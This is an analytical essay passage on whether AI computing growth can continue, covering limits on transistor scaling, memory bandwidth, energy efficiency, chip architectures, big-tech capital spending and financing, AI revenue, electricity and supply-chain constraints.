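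Manufacturers overcame these problems with shorter-wavelength light, a more precise way of implanting impurities, lower voltages and better insulators. According to Moravec, many of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, barely noticed by engineers who were busy perfecting the existing processes. Companies paid to develop them once the need became urgent.

The second wave of warnings came in 1996, when scientific magazines and national newspapers worried that progress might end in about a decade. Chip features were nearing 0.1 micrometres. Electrons would soon "tunnel" out of the transistors, a quantum effect in which they pass through a barrier that ought to stop them. The wiring was getting crowded, and heat was increasing. Bostrom, writing around the same time, expected silicon to reach its limit around 2007, but chip makers were still shrinking silicon transistors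 long after that.

Moravec was right that chips would keep improving but wrong about how. He expected that below about 0.01 micrometres, new devices that exploit the wave-like behaviour of electrons could replace the ordinary transistor, but the industry kept the transistor and changed its shape.

The new transistor shape also averted a problem predicted in the early 2000s, when the industry's own roadmap projected that leakage would soon account for most of the power a processor used. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated that if each of an H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamperes, a figure reported for some transistors, leakage alone would use 520 of the chip's 700 watts. At the leakage measured in transistors whose gate wraps around several sides of the channel, the total would be about a hundredth of a watt.

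A list of unsolved problems is therefore a poor guide to when progress will stop, but individual trends can still end. Heat was on the list in the 1970s and again in 1996, when the pessimists gave the industry about ten years. Clock speeds stalled sooner than that, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the second warning because the first had proved wrong. Chips still kept improving, because designers could switch to parallel processors.

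### How much smaller can transistors get?

Silicon's crystal pattern repeats about every half nanometre, so a 3-micrometre feature on a 1970s chip spanned some 5,500 repeats. According to *Основа наших технологій*, from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, neighbouring gates on a "2-nanometre" chip are 45 to 50 nanometres apart, which is fewer than 100 repeats. The channel under each gate is shorter still, and once it is less than about 10 nanometres long, electrons tunnel through it even when the gate is off.

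Ho and colleagues cite estimates of 0.5 to 3 nanometres for the smallest possible gate. The industry does not plan to approach that limit. Its 2022 roadmap projected that the spacing between gates would fall only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037.

Heat gets harder to remove as well. Newer transistors each use less power than older ones, but they sit so close together that hot spots form on the chip. The latest transistors also have channels made of very thin sheets of silicon, which conduct heat worse than a solid block.

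TSMC's own figures show that the gains in chip density from each new process have become small. Its 2-nanometre process offers a little over 15% more density than its 3-nanometre one, the company's Geoffrey Yeap wrote in a paper quoted by Lapedus in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. TSMC expects the next full generation, A14, to enter production in 2028 with more than 20% higher logic density and up to 30% lower power use at the same speed. N2U, a variant announced in between, adds 2% to 3% to density, according to TSMC (2026).

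If transistor density rises 20% between the end of 2025 and 2028, it will take about ten years to double at that rate. Density grew by about 50% a year from 1998 to 2010, according to *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası* on the Turkish news site DonanımHaber. Moore's law in the strict sense has slowed to a fraction of its old pace, at least for transistors laid side by side. The drop in power is more useful, since a chip that does the same work on 30% less power is 1.4 times as efficient.

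The next plan is to stack transistors. Every logic circuit pairs two types of transistor, which now sit side by side, and a complementary transistor (CFET) stacks one type on the other. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that CFETs become viable in the "0.7-nanometre" generation planned by imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the major chip makers. DonanımHaber dates that generation to 2034 and adds that CFETs could raise density by up to 80%. It also reports that stacking, finer wires and better design together might raise density 10 to 12 times. If all of that arrived by 2040, density would double about every four years.

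Chip makers could also replace the silicon channel with a material only a few atoms thick. In *Post-silicon era gets closer*, James (2026) reported that imec, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, had built such transistors on standard production equipment, and that 94% of them worked. That share is good for a laboratory but far too low for a product. By the simple model of faulty chips given earlier, only about one in 500 circuits with 100 such transistors would work.

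### Memory and the cost of moving data

Processors keep the data they need most urgently in SRAM, a fast memory on the chip that normally uses six transistors for each bit. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that TSMC's smallest SRAM cell took up 0.021 square micrometres on both its 5-nanometre process and the main version of its 3-nanometre process. TSMC's *Memory* gives the same cell size for the 2-nanometre process, though a better layout fits 10% more memory into a given area.

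WikiChip Fuse illustrates the effect with a chip of 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in memory. Moving from a 16-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one shrinks the chip from 255 to 44 square millimetres, but raises memory's share of the area from 18% to nearly 30%. If a later process halved the area of the logic and left the memory unchanged, the chip would shrink by only 36%, and memory would fill 44% of it.

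Most of an AI model's data is too big for SRAM and sits in separate memory chips. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives from memory, rose only 17-fold. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Its price per gigabyte rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary memory got much cheaper between 2022 and 2025, but all memory prices jumped in 2026.

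Individual memory chips are also improving more slowly. Their capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but Ma and Patterson expect the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, to take more than ten years.

Moving data takes energy as well as time. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic. Programs save most of this energy by reusing each number many times after fetching it.

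Programs have to reuse data more as chips' arithmetic speed grows faster than the rate at which chips can fetch it. John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford, gave figures for Google's TPU chips in slides for a January 2026 talk. The TPU v2 did 46 trillion 16-bit operations per second and fetched 600 billion bytes per second, or 77 operations per byte. The TPU v7 does 2,300 trillion operations and fetches 7.37 trillion bytes per second, or 312 operations per byte. On the v7, a program that does fewer than 312 operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time.

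A language model writing text can leave most of a chip's arithmetic units waiting for data from memory. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must again read the parameters the model needs. When serving one user, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with each 16-bit parameter, or one operation per byte read. That would keep about 0.3% of a TPU v7's arithmetic units busy. Companies keep far more of them busy by answering many users at once, so the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of those users.

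### Joules per operation

A machine's power divided by its speed gives the energy it uses per operation. The table assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. For the H100, the table uses the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

| | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| H100, per operation | 700 watts | 7 × 10^−13 joules |
| Brain, per operation | 20 watts | 2 × 10^−14 joules |
| Landauer's minimum, per bit erased | | 2.9 × 10^−21 joules |

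On these figures, the brain is 35 times as energy-efficient as the H100. That ratio is only as certain as the estimate of the brain's speed. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the H100 already uses less energy per operation than the brain does. If it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the H100 uses 3,500 times as much.

Landauer's minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, here 300 kelvin (27°C). The H100 uses about 240 million times this much energy per operation, but that doesn't mean chips could become 240 million times more efficient, because the minimum applies to erasing one bit and an arithmetic operation involves many. Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes a circuit of about 300 transistors, about 30 of which switch each time. A transistor must also hold 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, or random heat motion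 will corrupt its contents.

A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as much circuitry, so even in Ho and colleagues' most favourable case, the switching in a 16-bit operation uses about 5,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for a bit. The wires between the transistors use additional energy.

Ho and colleagues combined the two costs in a formula:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch, with one wire for each. Q is the energy per switch, C is the capacitance of a wire per unit length, L is the wire's length and V is the voltage. Each quantity was given an optimistic and a pessimistic value, and the result was calculated for many random combinations. Voltage has a large effect because the formula squares it. Chips run on about 0.7 volts. The values used range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, which changes the energy in the wires by a factor of 36.

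The central estimate is that conventional chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, which is 7.7 doublings. If the efficiency of graphics chips keeps doubling every 2.7 years, they would reach that limit about 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s. The estimate could be off by roughly a factor of five either way, which moves the date to the late 2030s or to about 2050. At the central estimate, a chip would use 3.4 × 10^−15 joules per operation, a sixth of what the table gives for the brain.

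The limit matters for the forecast of a $1,000 brain because running a chip also costs money. Ho and colleagues calculated that the electricity to run an H100 for five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price at the time. If the chip cost $1,000 but used as much power, the electricity would cost three times as much as the chip. With a 207-fold gain in efficiency, the electricity would cost about $15.

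The calculation covers only digital chips that lose the energy of each switch as heat. It excludes reversible designs, which would recover some of that energy, and chips that compute with light or inside their memory.

### Did chips peak in 2018?

Tim Dettmers, whose calculation gave one of the highest estimates of the brain's power, thinks the improvement is already over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from December 2025, he argued that graphics chips reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he says, makers have added features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, special circuits for moving data, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

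He considers that list exhausted. His own research on number formats led him to think that further changes can only trade memory against speed. Better designs for whole racks of chips will help for a while, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computing, and chips no longer get cheaper fast enough to offset the expense, so he expected AI scaling to continue for only "maybe one, maybe two more years".

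Chip makers have gained a lot of speed from smaller number formats, but they can't repeat that gain many times. Formats have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and can be halved at most twice more. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that a model trains 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and that converting a finished model to 4 bits loses little accuracy. Hennessy wrote that the easy gains from specialised chips in general were also "largely harvested".

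The date is harder to defend. Epoch AI's index rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, even though it discounts most of the gain from lower precision. The discount cancels only a doubling of speed, while NVIDIA lists Blackwell's peak 4-bit speed as three times its 8-bit speed. If the GB300's score depends on its 4-bit speed, as seems likely, correcting for this lowers its gain over the P100 from 37-fold to about 25-fold, which is still 43% a year.

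Those comparisons start in 2016 and 2023. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, is a better starting point for testing Dettmers's claim because it already had 16-bit arithmetic, matrix units and high-bandwidth memory. An H100 bought in 2025 had eight to ten times the V100's peak 16-bit speed and cost about twice as much, after inflation, as a V100 did in 2020. A dollar therefore bought four to five times as much arithmetic, without using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

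Dettmers has a better case on memory, which is central to his argument. He points out that making transistors smaller makes arithmetic more efficient but does much less for moving data over a distance. By Ma and Patterson's figures for each generation of memory, the H100's maximum bandwidth was about 3.3 times the V100's. At twice the price, it provided only about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar, so a program limited by memory bandwidth would have gained little for the money.

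Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and chips running finished models often use less than 10%. Fu thinks better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the rest. He also notes that the models available then had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest ones.

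Fu's figures show that developers could get more out of existing AI chips, but this gain is also limited. Even perfect use of the hardware would make training only five times as fast, which is about four years' progress at Epoch AI's rate. Much of the waste comes from the bandwidth shortage that worries Dettmers, so programmers can't remove it just by writing better code. The two men debated this in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers again stressed memory and Fu stressed the unused performance.

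It is too early to judge Dettmers's prediction about AI, because its deadline is the end of 2027. His claim that chips peaked in 2018 is wrong if it refers to the price of arithmetic.

### More researchers for each doubling

Chips can keep improving only if somebody keeps funding the research, which has become much more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth in chip density with the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing the total research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. From 1971 to 2014, density doubled about every two years, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold.

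Over some 21 doublings, this means that each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. If the last doubling took two years and the industry then stopped adding researchers, the same relation implies that the next would take 2.3 years and the one after that 2.6. Five more doublings would take about 15 years instead of ten.

Unlike the size of an atom, this limit slows progress gradually, and more money can offset the slowdown. It also makes growth depend more on demand, since each generation of research needs larger sales to pay for it.

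### Stacked chips and faster memory

Stacking is the nearest alternative to shrinking, and AI chips already depend on it for their memory. TSMC is also putting more chips side by side in each package. It plans a package for 2028 with about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory, according to the trade publication AEI. As with Blackwell's two pieces of silicon, the extra speed costs more.

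Placing a processor directly under its memory could save more power. Ma and Patterson report that putting the arithmetic into the bottom layer of a memory stack cuts power to between a half and a third, because data has less distance to travel. Wider connections between the layers could also raise bandwidth. But a stack is harder to cool than the same chips laid flat, because it has less surface area. One way to limit the heat is to run the processor slowly. This barely slows a language model's text generation, because the processor spends most of that time waiting for memory.

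Stacking also has a manufacturing limit. Companies make the layers separately and then join them, so the connections between layers are much sparser than those within a layer, as Shivam explains in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*.

Ma and Patterson also recommend stacks of flash, the kind of memory in phones and memory cards. They estimate that a flash stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as a stack of ordinary memory, with similar bandwidth. This could help with the memory gap described in the previous section, since the brain's 10^14 synapses, at one byte each, would fill about 200 such stacks instead of the memory of 1,250 H100s. But flash wears out if a program rewrites it often, so it suits a model whose parameters no longer change. A machine that kept learning, as a brain does, would still need ordinary memory for the parameters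 it was changing.

### Optical, analogue and brain-like chips

Light is already useful for carrying data between chips. TSMC planned to start producing optical links inside the package in 2026. AEI reports that these should be twice as power-efficient as plug-in links, with a tenth of the delay.

Computing with light is much less advanced. In April 2025, the American company Lightmatter described in Nature an optical processor that ran standard image and language models almost as accurately as an ordinary chip. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts, or 0.84 trillion per joule. Lightmatter had shown that the method works, but its processor was less efficient than the H100, a three-year-old electronic chip that does about 1.4 trillion operations per joule at its peak.

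An analogue chip represents numbers as physical quantities, such as voltages or the brightness of a beam, and multiplies them through physical processes. This can save a lot of energy, but noise limits the chip's accuracy, and converting the results back to digital form can use as much energy as the chip saves. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described an analogue computer that avoids most of the conversions by combining light with analogue electronics. They projected that a full-sized version could do 500 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, against about 3 trillion for the H100. The machine they built handled only a few hundred parameters at a time, while large language models can have a trillion or more, so the projection depends on an enormous increase in size.

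Brain-like (or neuromorphic) chips haven't yet come close to the brain's efficiency. They keep memory and processing together, and their artificial neurons stay idle until a signal arrives. The potential power saving is large because most neurons in a brain are silent at any moment. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, holds 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses up to 2,600 watts. Storing 10^14 synapses would take about 780 of these systems and about 2 megawatts, 100,000 times the power of a brain. The 1,250 H100s that could hold the same number at one byte each would use less than half as much power. The comparison is a little unfair to Hala Point, which is much better suited than an H100 to simulating sparse signals.

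## Can spending, electricity and supply keep growing?

Better chips account for less than half of the current growth in AI computing. The rest comes from buyers spending more each year, and they can't keep increasing their spending at this rate for much longer unless AI earns far more than it does now. Shortages of electricity and memory chips have so far delayed projects without stopping the growth, but the amount of power needed is getting very large.

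### How much of the growth is money?

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Spending was therefore growing by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49, or about 1.7, a year. If buyers stopped raising their budgets, the computing power sold would take 21 months to double instead of nine.

Rising spending matters even more for the largest AI models. Their training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, doubling about every two years instead of every five months.

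Epoch AI found some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, though they weren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales.

A spending freeze would take longer to affect the total stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that stock tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so buyers added about 13 million that year. If they had then frozen their spending, the improvement in chips would still have let them double the stock in 2026 and increase it by about three quarters in 2027.

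Training compute has grown faster than the total supply partly because training runs have got longer and partly because the leading developers have taken a larger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

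After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the whole industry would have to multiply its spending by 4 / 1.49, or about 2.7, every year. Epoch AI concluded that the growth in computing behind recent AI progress can't continue "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

A freeze would matter less for Moravec's $1,000 machine. When the owner of a data centre spends ten times as much, a household gets more computing for its money only if those sales help pay for the development of better chips.

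AI developers would also keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and late 2025, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year among the models with the best results for their price. To isolate the effect of better software, they looked only at models that any company may run, because competition keeps profit margins on these low. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining drop in cost was about threefold a year.

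The threefold figure covers less than two years, and the gains were uneven. On the science test, the cost of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Developers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better software, so a spending freeze would probably slow this progress too.

### Another 77% a year

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025. After the first quarter of 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more. The table shows what they would spend if that growth rate continued every year until 2030, and compares it with US economic output (GDP) in 2026, using Epoch AI's figure that $1 trillion is about 3% of that GDP.

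| | Spending by the four companies | Share of 2026 US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 12% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 21% |

All American businesses together invest roughly 14% of GDP in buildings, equipment and software. By 2029 these four companies would be spending nearly that much, and by 2030 50% more. The 2030 figure is implausible even though some of the money goes to other countries and the economy will grow. The rise of 2026 can't be repeated four times unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

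The companies' own plans already suggest that spending will rise more slowly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up their forecasts at the end of October and got $720 to $740 billion for 2026. For 2027 he had only early remarks that spending would "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more", and from these he thought a combined total of $1 trillion was likely, a rise of about 37%. Bank of America's estimate for 2027, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), goes up to $1.16 trillion for the large data-centre companies.

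New buyers could make up some of the difference. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, expected to invest $88 billion in 2026 and planned $278 billion for 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. If we add SpaceX to the four companies and use Fitzgerald's $1 trillion figure, total spending would rise about 56% in 2027, but SpaceX would have to triple its own spending in one year.

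The next table shows how quickly the computing power sold would grow if spending grew at different rates, assuming that performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year and chips' share of spending stays constant.

| Annual rise in spending | Growth in computing power sold | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 77% (plans for 2026) | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| 37% ($1 trillion in 2027) | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
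| 23% (recent growth in cash flow) | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| None | 1.5-fold | 21 months |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic, since part of the improvement in chips depends on growing sales.

### From cash flow to borrowing

Until 2026 the big companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. In a June comparison that also included Oracle, Epoch AI found that this cash was growing about 23% a year and capital expenditure about 70%. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake the cash around the third quarter of 2026.

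At least for the four largest companies, combined spending overtook cash from operations on schedule. In that quarter, Finance.ua reports, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than its operations brought in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Spending passed operating cash at Alphabet and Meta earlier than their own trends implied, though a European Commission fine and a bill for chip inventory widened Alphabet's shortfall.

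If both growth rates continue, the companies will soon depend heavily on outside funding. A year after spending matches the cash coming in, spending will have grown 1.7-fold and incoming cash 1.23-fold, so lenders and shareholders will have to provide 28% of the spending. Their share will rise to 48% after two years and 62% after three.

The companies have started to raise the money. The five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta $95 billion. Investors didn't like the third-quarter results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reported that the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value, including about $500 billion that Alphabet lost in a single day.

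A sudden stop still looks unlikely in the next year or two, because the companies have signed contracts. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of purchases over several years, more than four times its capital expenditure for all of 2026.

Smaller companies can borrow too, if a stronger one agrees to cover the lenders' losses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips for Anthropic. A separate company owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt. The main part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%.

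Epoch AI thinks deals like this make it unlikely that financing will be the first limit on the leading developers. Another $15 billion of loans paid for data centres, with Google covering part of the risk. Investors arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026. But the arrangement also means that if Anthropic failed, Broadcom and Google would lose a large customer and have to pay some of its bills at the same time.

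### Does AI earn enough?

OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). This figure is a run rate, which extends recent revenue over a full year. It combines over $40 billion for OpenAI with $65 billion for Anthropic, and is based largely on press reports rather than audited accounts. When a customer buys through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share of the price as revenue, while Anthropic counts all of it.

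The cloud companies' figures are more reliable because they come from published results. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion, up 39% in a year, and Google's took in $30.7 billion, up 103%. These sums include revenue from ordinary cloud services and the rent AI developers pay for chips, so we can't simply add them to the developers' revenue.

People who think AI investment is a bubble compare AI's revenue with spending on its infrastructure. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach puts direct AI revenue at about 15% of that spending. He cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify the spending, when it was earning perhaps $50 to $100 billion. Revenue has grown a lot since then. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts it at $175 billion a year for all generative AI in June 2026. But spending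 has grown too, so that is still only about 18% of the $1 trillion a year that AI investment was approaching.

The comparison is too harsh, though, because a data centre bought this year will earn money for several years. Alphabet says about 65% of its technical investment goes on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on buildings, which last seven to forty. If we split $1 trillion the same way and assume the buildings last twenty years, the assets lose about $126 billion of value a year.

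Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so $1 trillion of construction adds about $24 billion a year in operating costs. If investors also want a 10% return, the total is roughly $250 billion a year. The whole industry's revenue in June would have covered about 70% of that. Each further trillion of construction adds another $250 billion a year, and if the servers became obsolete after three years instead of six, the annual total per trillion would be nearer $360 billion.

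But much of this equipment isn't used to sell AI models. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Meta, for instance, uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and the $175 billion excludes advertising revenue.

There's also good evidence that customers want more computing than they can get. The rental price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would be unlikely in a glut. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even with record spending, there wasn't enough computing to meet demand. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre that opened in 2024, and part of its successor. Nobody would pay that much for older chips if falling prices were making them worthless, as Dubach fears.

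Anthropic's finances also look better than the 18% figure suggests. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, against the reported revenue of $65 billion. It has to share some of that revenue with Amazon and Google, and it has other costs. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than its reported revenue run rate in August. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* put the two companies' combined cash losses at more than $30 billion a year.

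The spending plans depend on revenue that doesn't exist yet, so high demand today doesn't guarantee that the investment will pay off. If the two developers' revenue tripled every year from August 2026, it would reach about $8.5 trillion by August 2030, more than the $7.1 trillion of capital expenditure in the table. If it only doubled each year, it would reach $1.7 trillion, too little to attract financing for $7.1 trillion of construction.

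Revenue growing threefold a year would match the present world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye, who don't offer this as a forecast. Either growth slows well before then, or AI will have transformed the economy. So far growth has sped up, from about threefold in 2024 to more than fourfold in 2025 and faster again in 2026, though You and Bye suspect it may have started to slow during 2026.

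If the sceptics are right and spending collapses, the installed chips will still work. Their owners would probably have to rent or sell them cheaply, so a crash could make brain-scale machines more affordable for a while but leave less money for the next generation of chips.

### Electricity

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four possible limits on the growth of training runs: electricity, chip production, training data, and signal delays across very large networks of chips. It concluded that AI developers would probably reach the electricity limit first.

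The calculation began with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit numbers by a factor of two, and spreading the run over more time by a factor of three. The run would then draw about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 did, or about 6 gigawatts. Few industrial plants use much more than one gigawatt. Epoch AI and the American power industry's research institute later estimated that the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

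Power supplies have grown faster than in the study's cautious central case. Its estimate for AI data centres in North America was 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, growing about 47% a year to 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. We can estimate the actual figure from OpenAI's use of 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At the same ratio, the equivalent of 16 million H100s operating worldwide needed about 18 gigawatts. If half were in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes, they needed about 9 gigawatts, three times the North American figure from two years earlier.

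Companies have managed this partly by spreading projects over many sites. Anthropic's five new data centres range from 168 to 430 megawatts, and several developers had already secured land and power for them. Land with a large grid connection is worth far more than land without one, because new connections can be slow to get and other customers may object. When Amazon wanted 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal would let Amazon avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

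The shortage causes delays. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. A company that can't get enough power from the grid can build its own gas or solar plants, but Epoch AI estimated that this takes three to five years from the decision to build. It also estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power AI chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, a large expense but one that a buyer who badly wants the chips can pay.

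Electricity comes close to limiting the spending in the first table, though. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the $14.7 trillion that the four companies would spend from 2027 to 2030 would build about 390 gigawatts of data centres. All the power plants in the United States produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. Some of the money would go on other things and some of the data centres would be abroad, but at the pace power companies now build, they could not add enough generating capacity in four years for even half of those data centres.

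Slower growth is easier to supply. If the power available to AI grew 47% a year, as in the study's central case, and chips kept getting about 28% more efficient each year, total computing capacity could grow about 1.9-fold a year. That is close to the rate the big companies could afford from their own cash flow.

### Memory, packaging and a few suppliers

High-bandwidth memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by spring 2026, according to Epoch AI. The three companies that make it also supply most of the world's ordinary memory chips. In New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies calls their power over prices unprecedented.

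Higher memory prices hurt some buyers more than others. If memory makes up 63% of the $6,400 it costs to make Nvidia's B200, doubling memory prices would add about $4,000 to the cost of a chip that sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia could absorb that and still make a large profit. Google and Amazon pay much closer to cost for their own chips, so the same increase would reduce their advantage in performance per dollar more.

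If there aren't enough memory chips to buy, the shortage matters more than the price. But high prices give memory makers a reason to build more factories, which takes a few years. Epoch AI estimates that even the memory due to ship by the end of 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once. I expect memory to delay growth and make each unit of computing more expensive for some years, but not permanently.

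The other shortage in chip production that the 2024 study identified was in advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory. The study projected that manufacturers would expand enough by 2030 for a single training run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Capacity seems to be expanding. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. These were equivalent to 2 million H100s, double the previous total. Some of the packaging capacity may have come from other customers, so one supplier's increase is weak evidence about the whole industry.

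The most advanced chips also depend on very few companies. TSMC makes the leading processors for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, mostly in Taiwan, and ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns. In normal times, this limits how fast output can grow, because TSMC must decide years ahead how many factories to build, and ASML must expand too. TSMC would bear much of the loss if AI demand faded, so it has reason to build less than its customers ask for.

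A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would have a much larger effect. Existing chips would keep running, but the world would lose most of its supply of new ones for the years it would take other companies to build and equip factories. The market could eventually recover, but such a disruption would count against the idea that growth in computing no longer depends on any particular company. That idea may have been true when many firms could make the best chips.

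### The forecast for 2030, two years later

The 2024 study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 needed in 2023, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chip production would both allow it. The supply of text, images and video would allow at least 6 × 10^28 operations and possibly a thousand times more, and communication delays between chips wouldn't matter below about 3 × 10^30 operations. The study left open whether anybody would pay for such a run.

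As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. That is 25 times the total for GPT-4, released a little over two years before Grok 4. Training compute therefore grew almost exactly fourfold a year, and the forecast was on track in mid-2025. Growth since then is hard to check because most developers keep their training compute secret.

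The Colossus 2 data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, could perform about 7 × 10^27 operations in nine months. This assumes it runs at 20% of peak speed, as large training runs often do. The total is 14 times what Grok 4's training needed, but reaching the 2030 forecast would take 28 times as many operations as that.

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site would be large enough by about late 2029. Known plans imply slower growth, with Meta's Hyperion expected to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That implies a doubling time of about eleven months, which would push the date to 2031. A developer could get there sooner by using several sites together.

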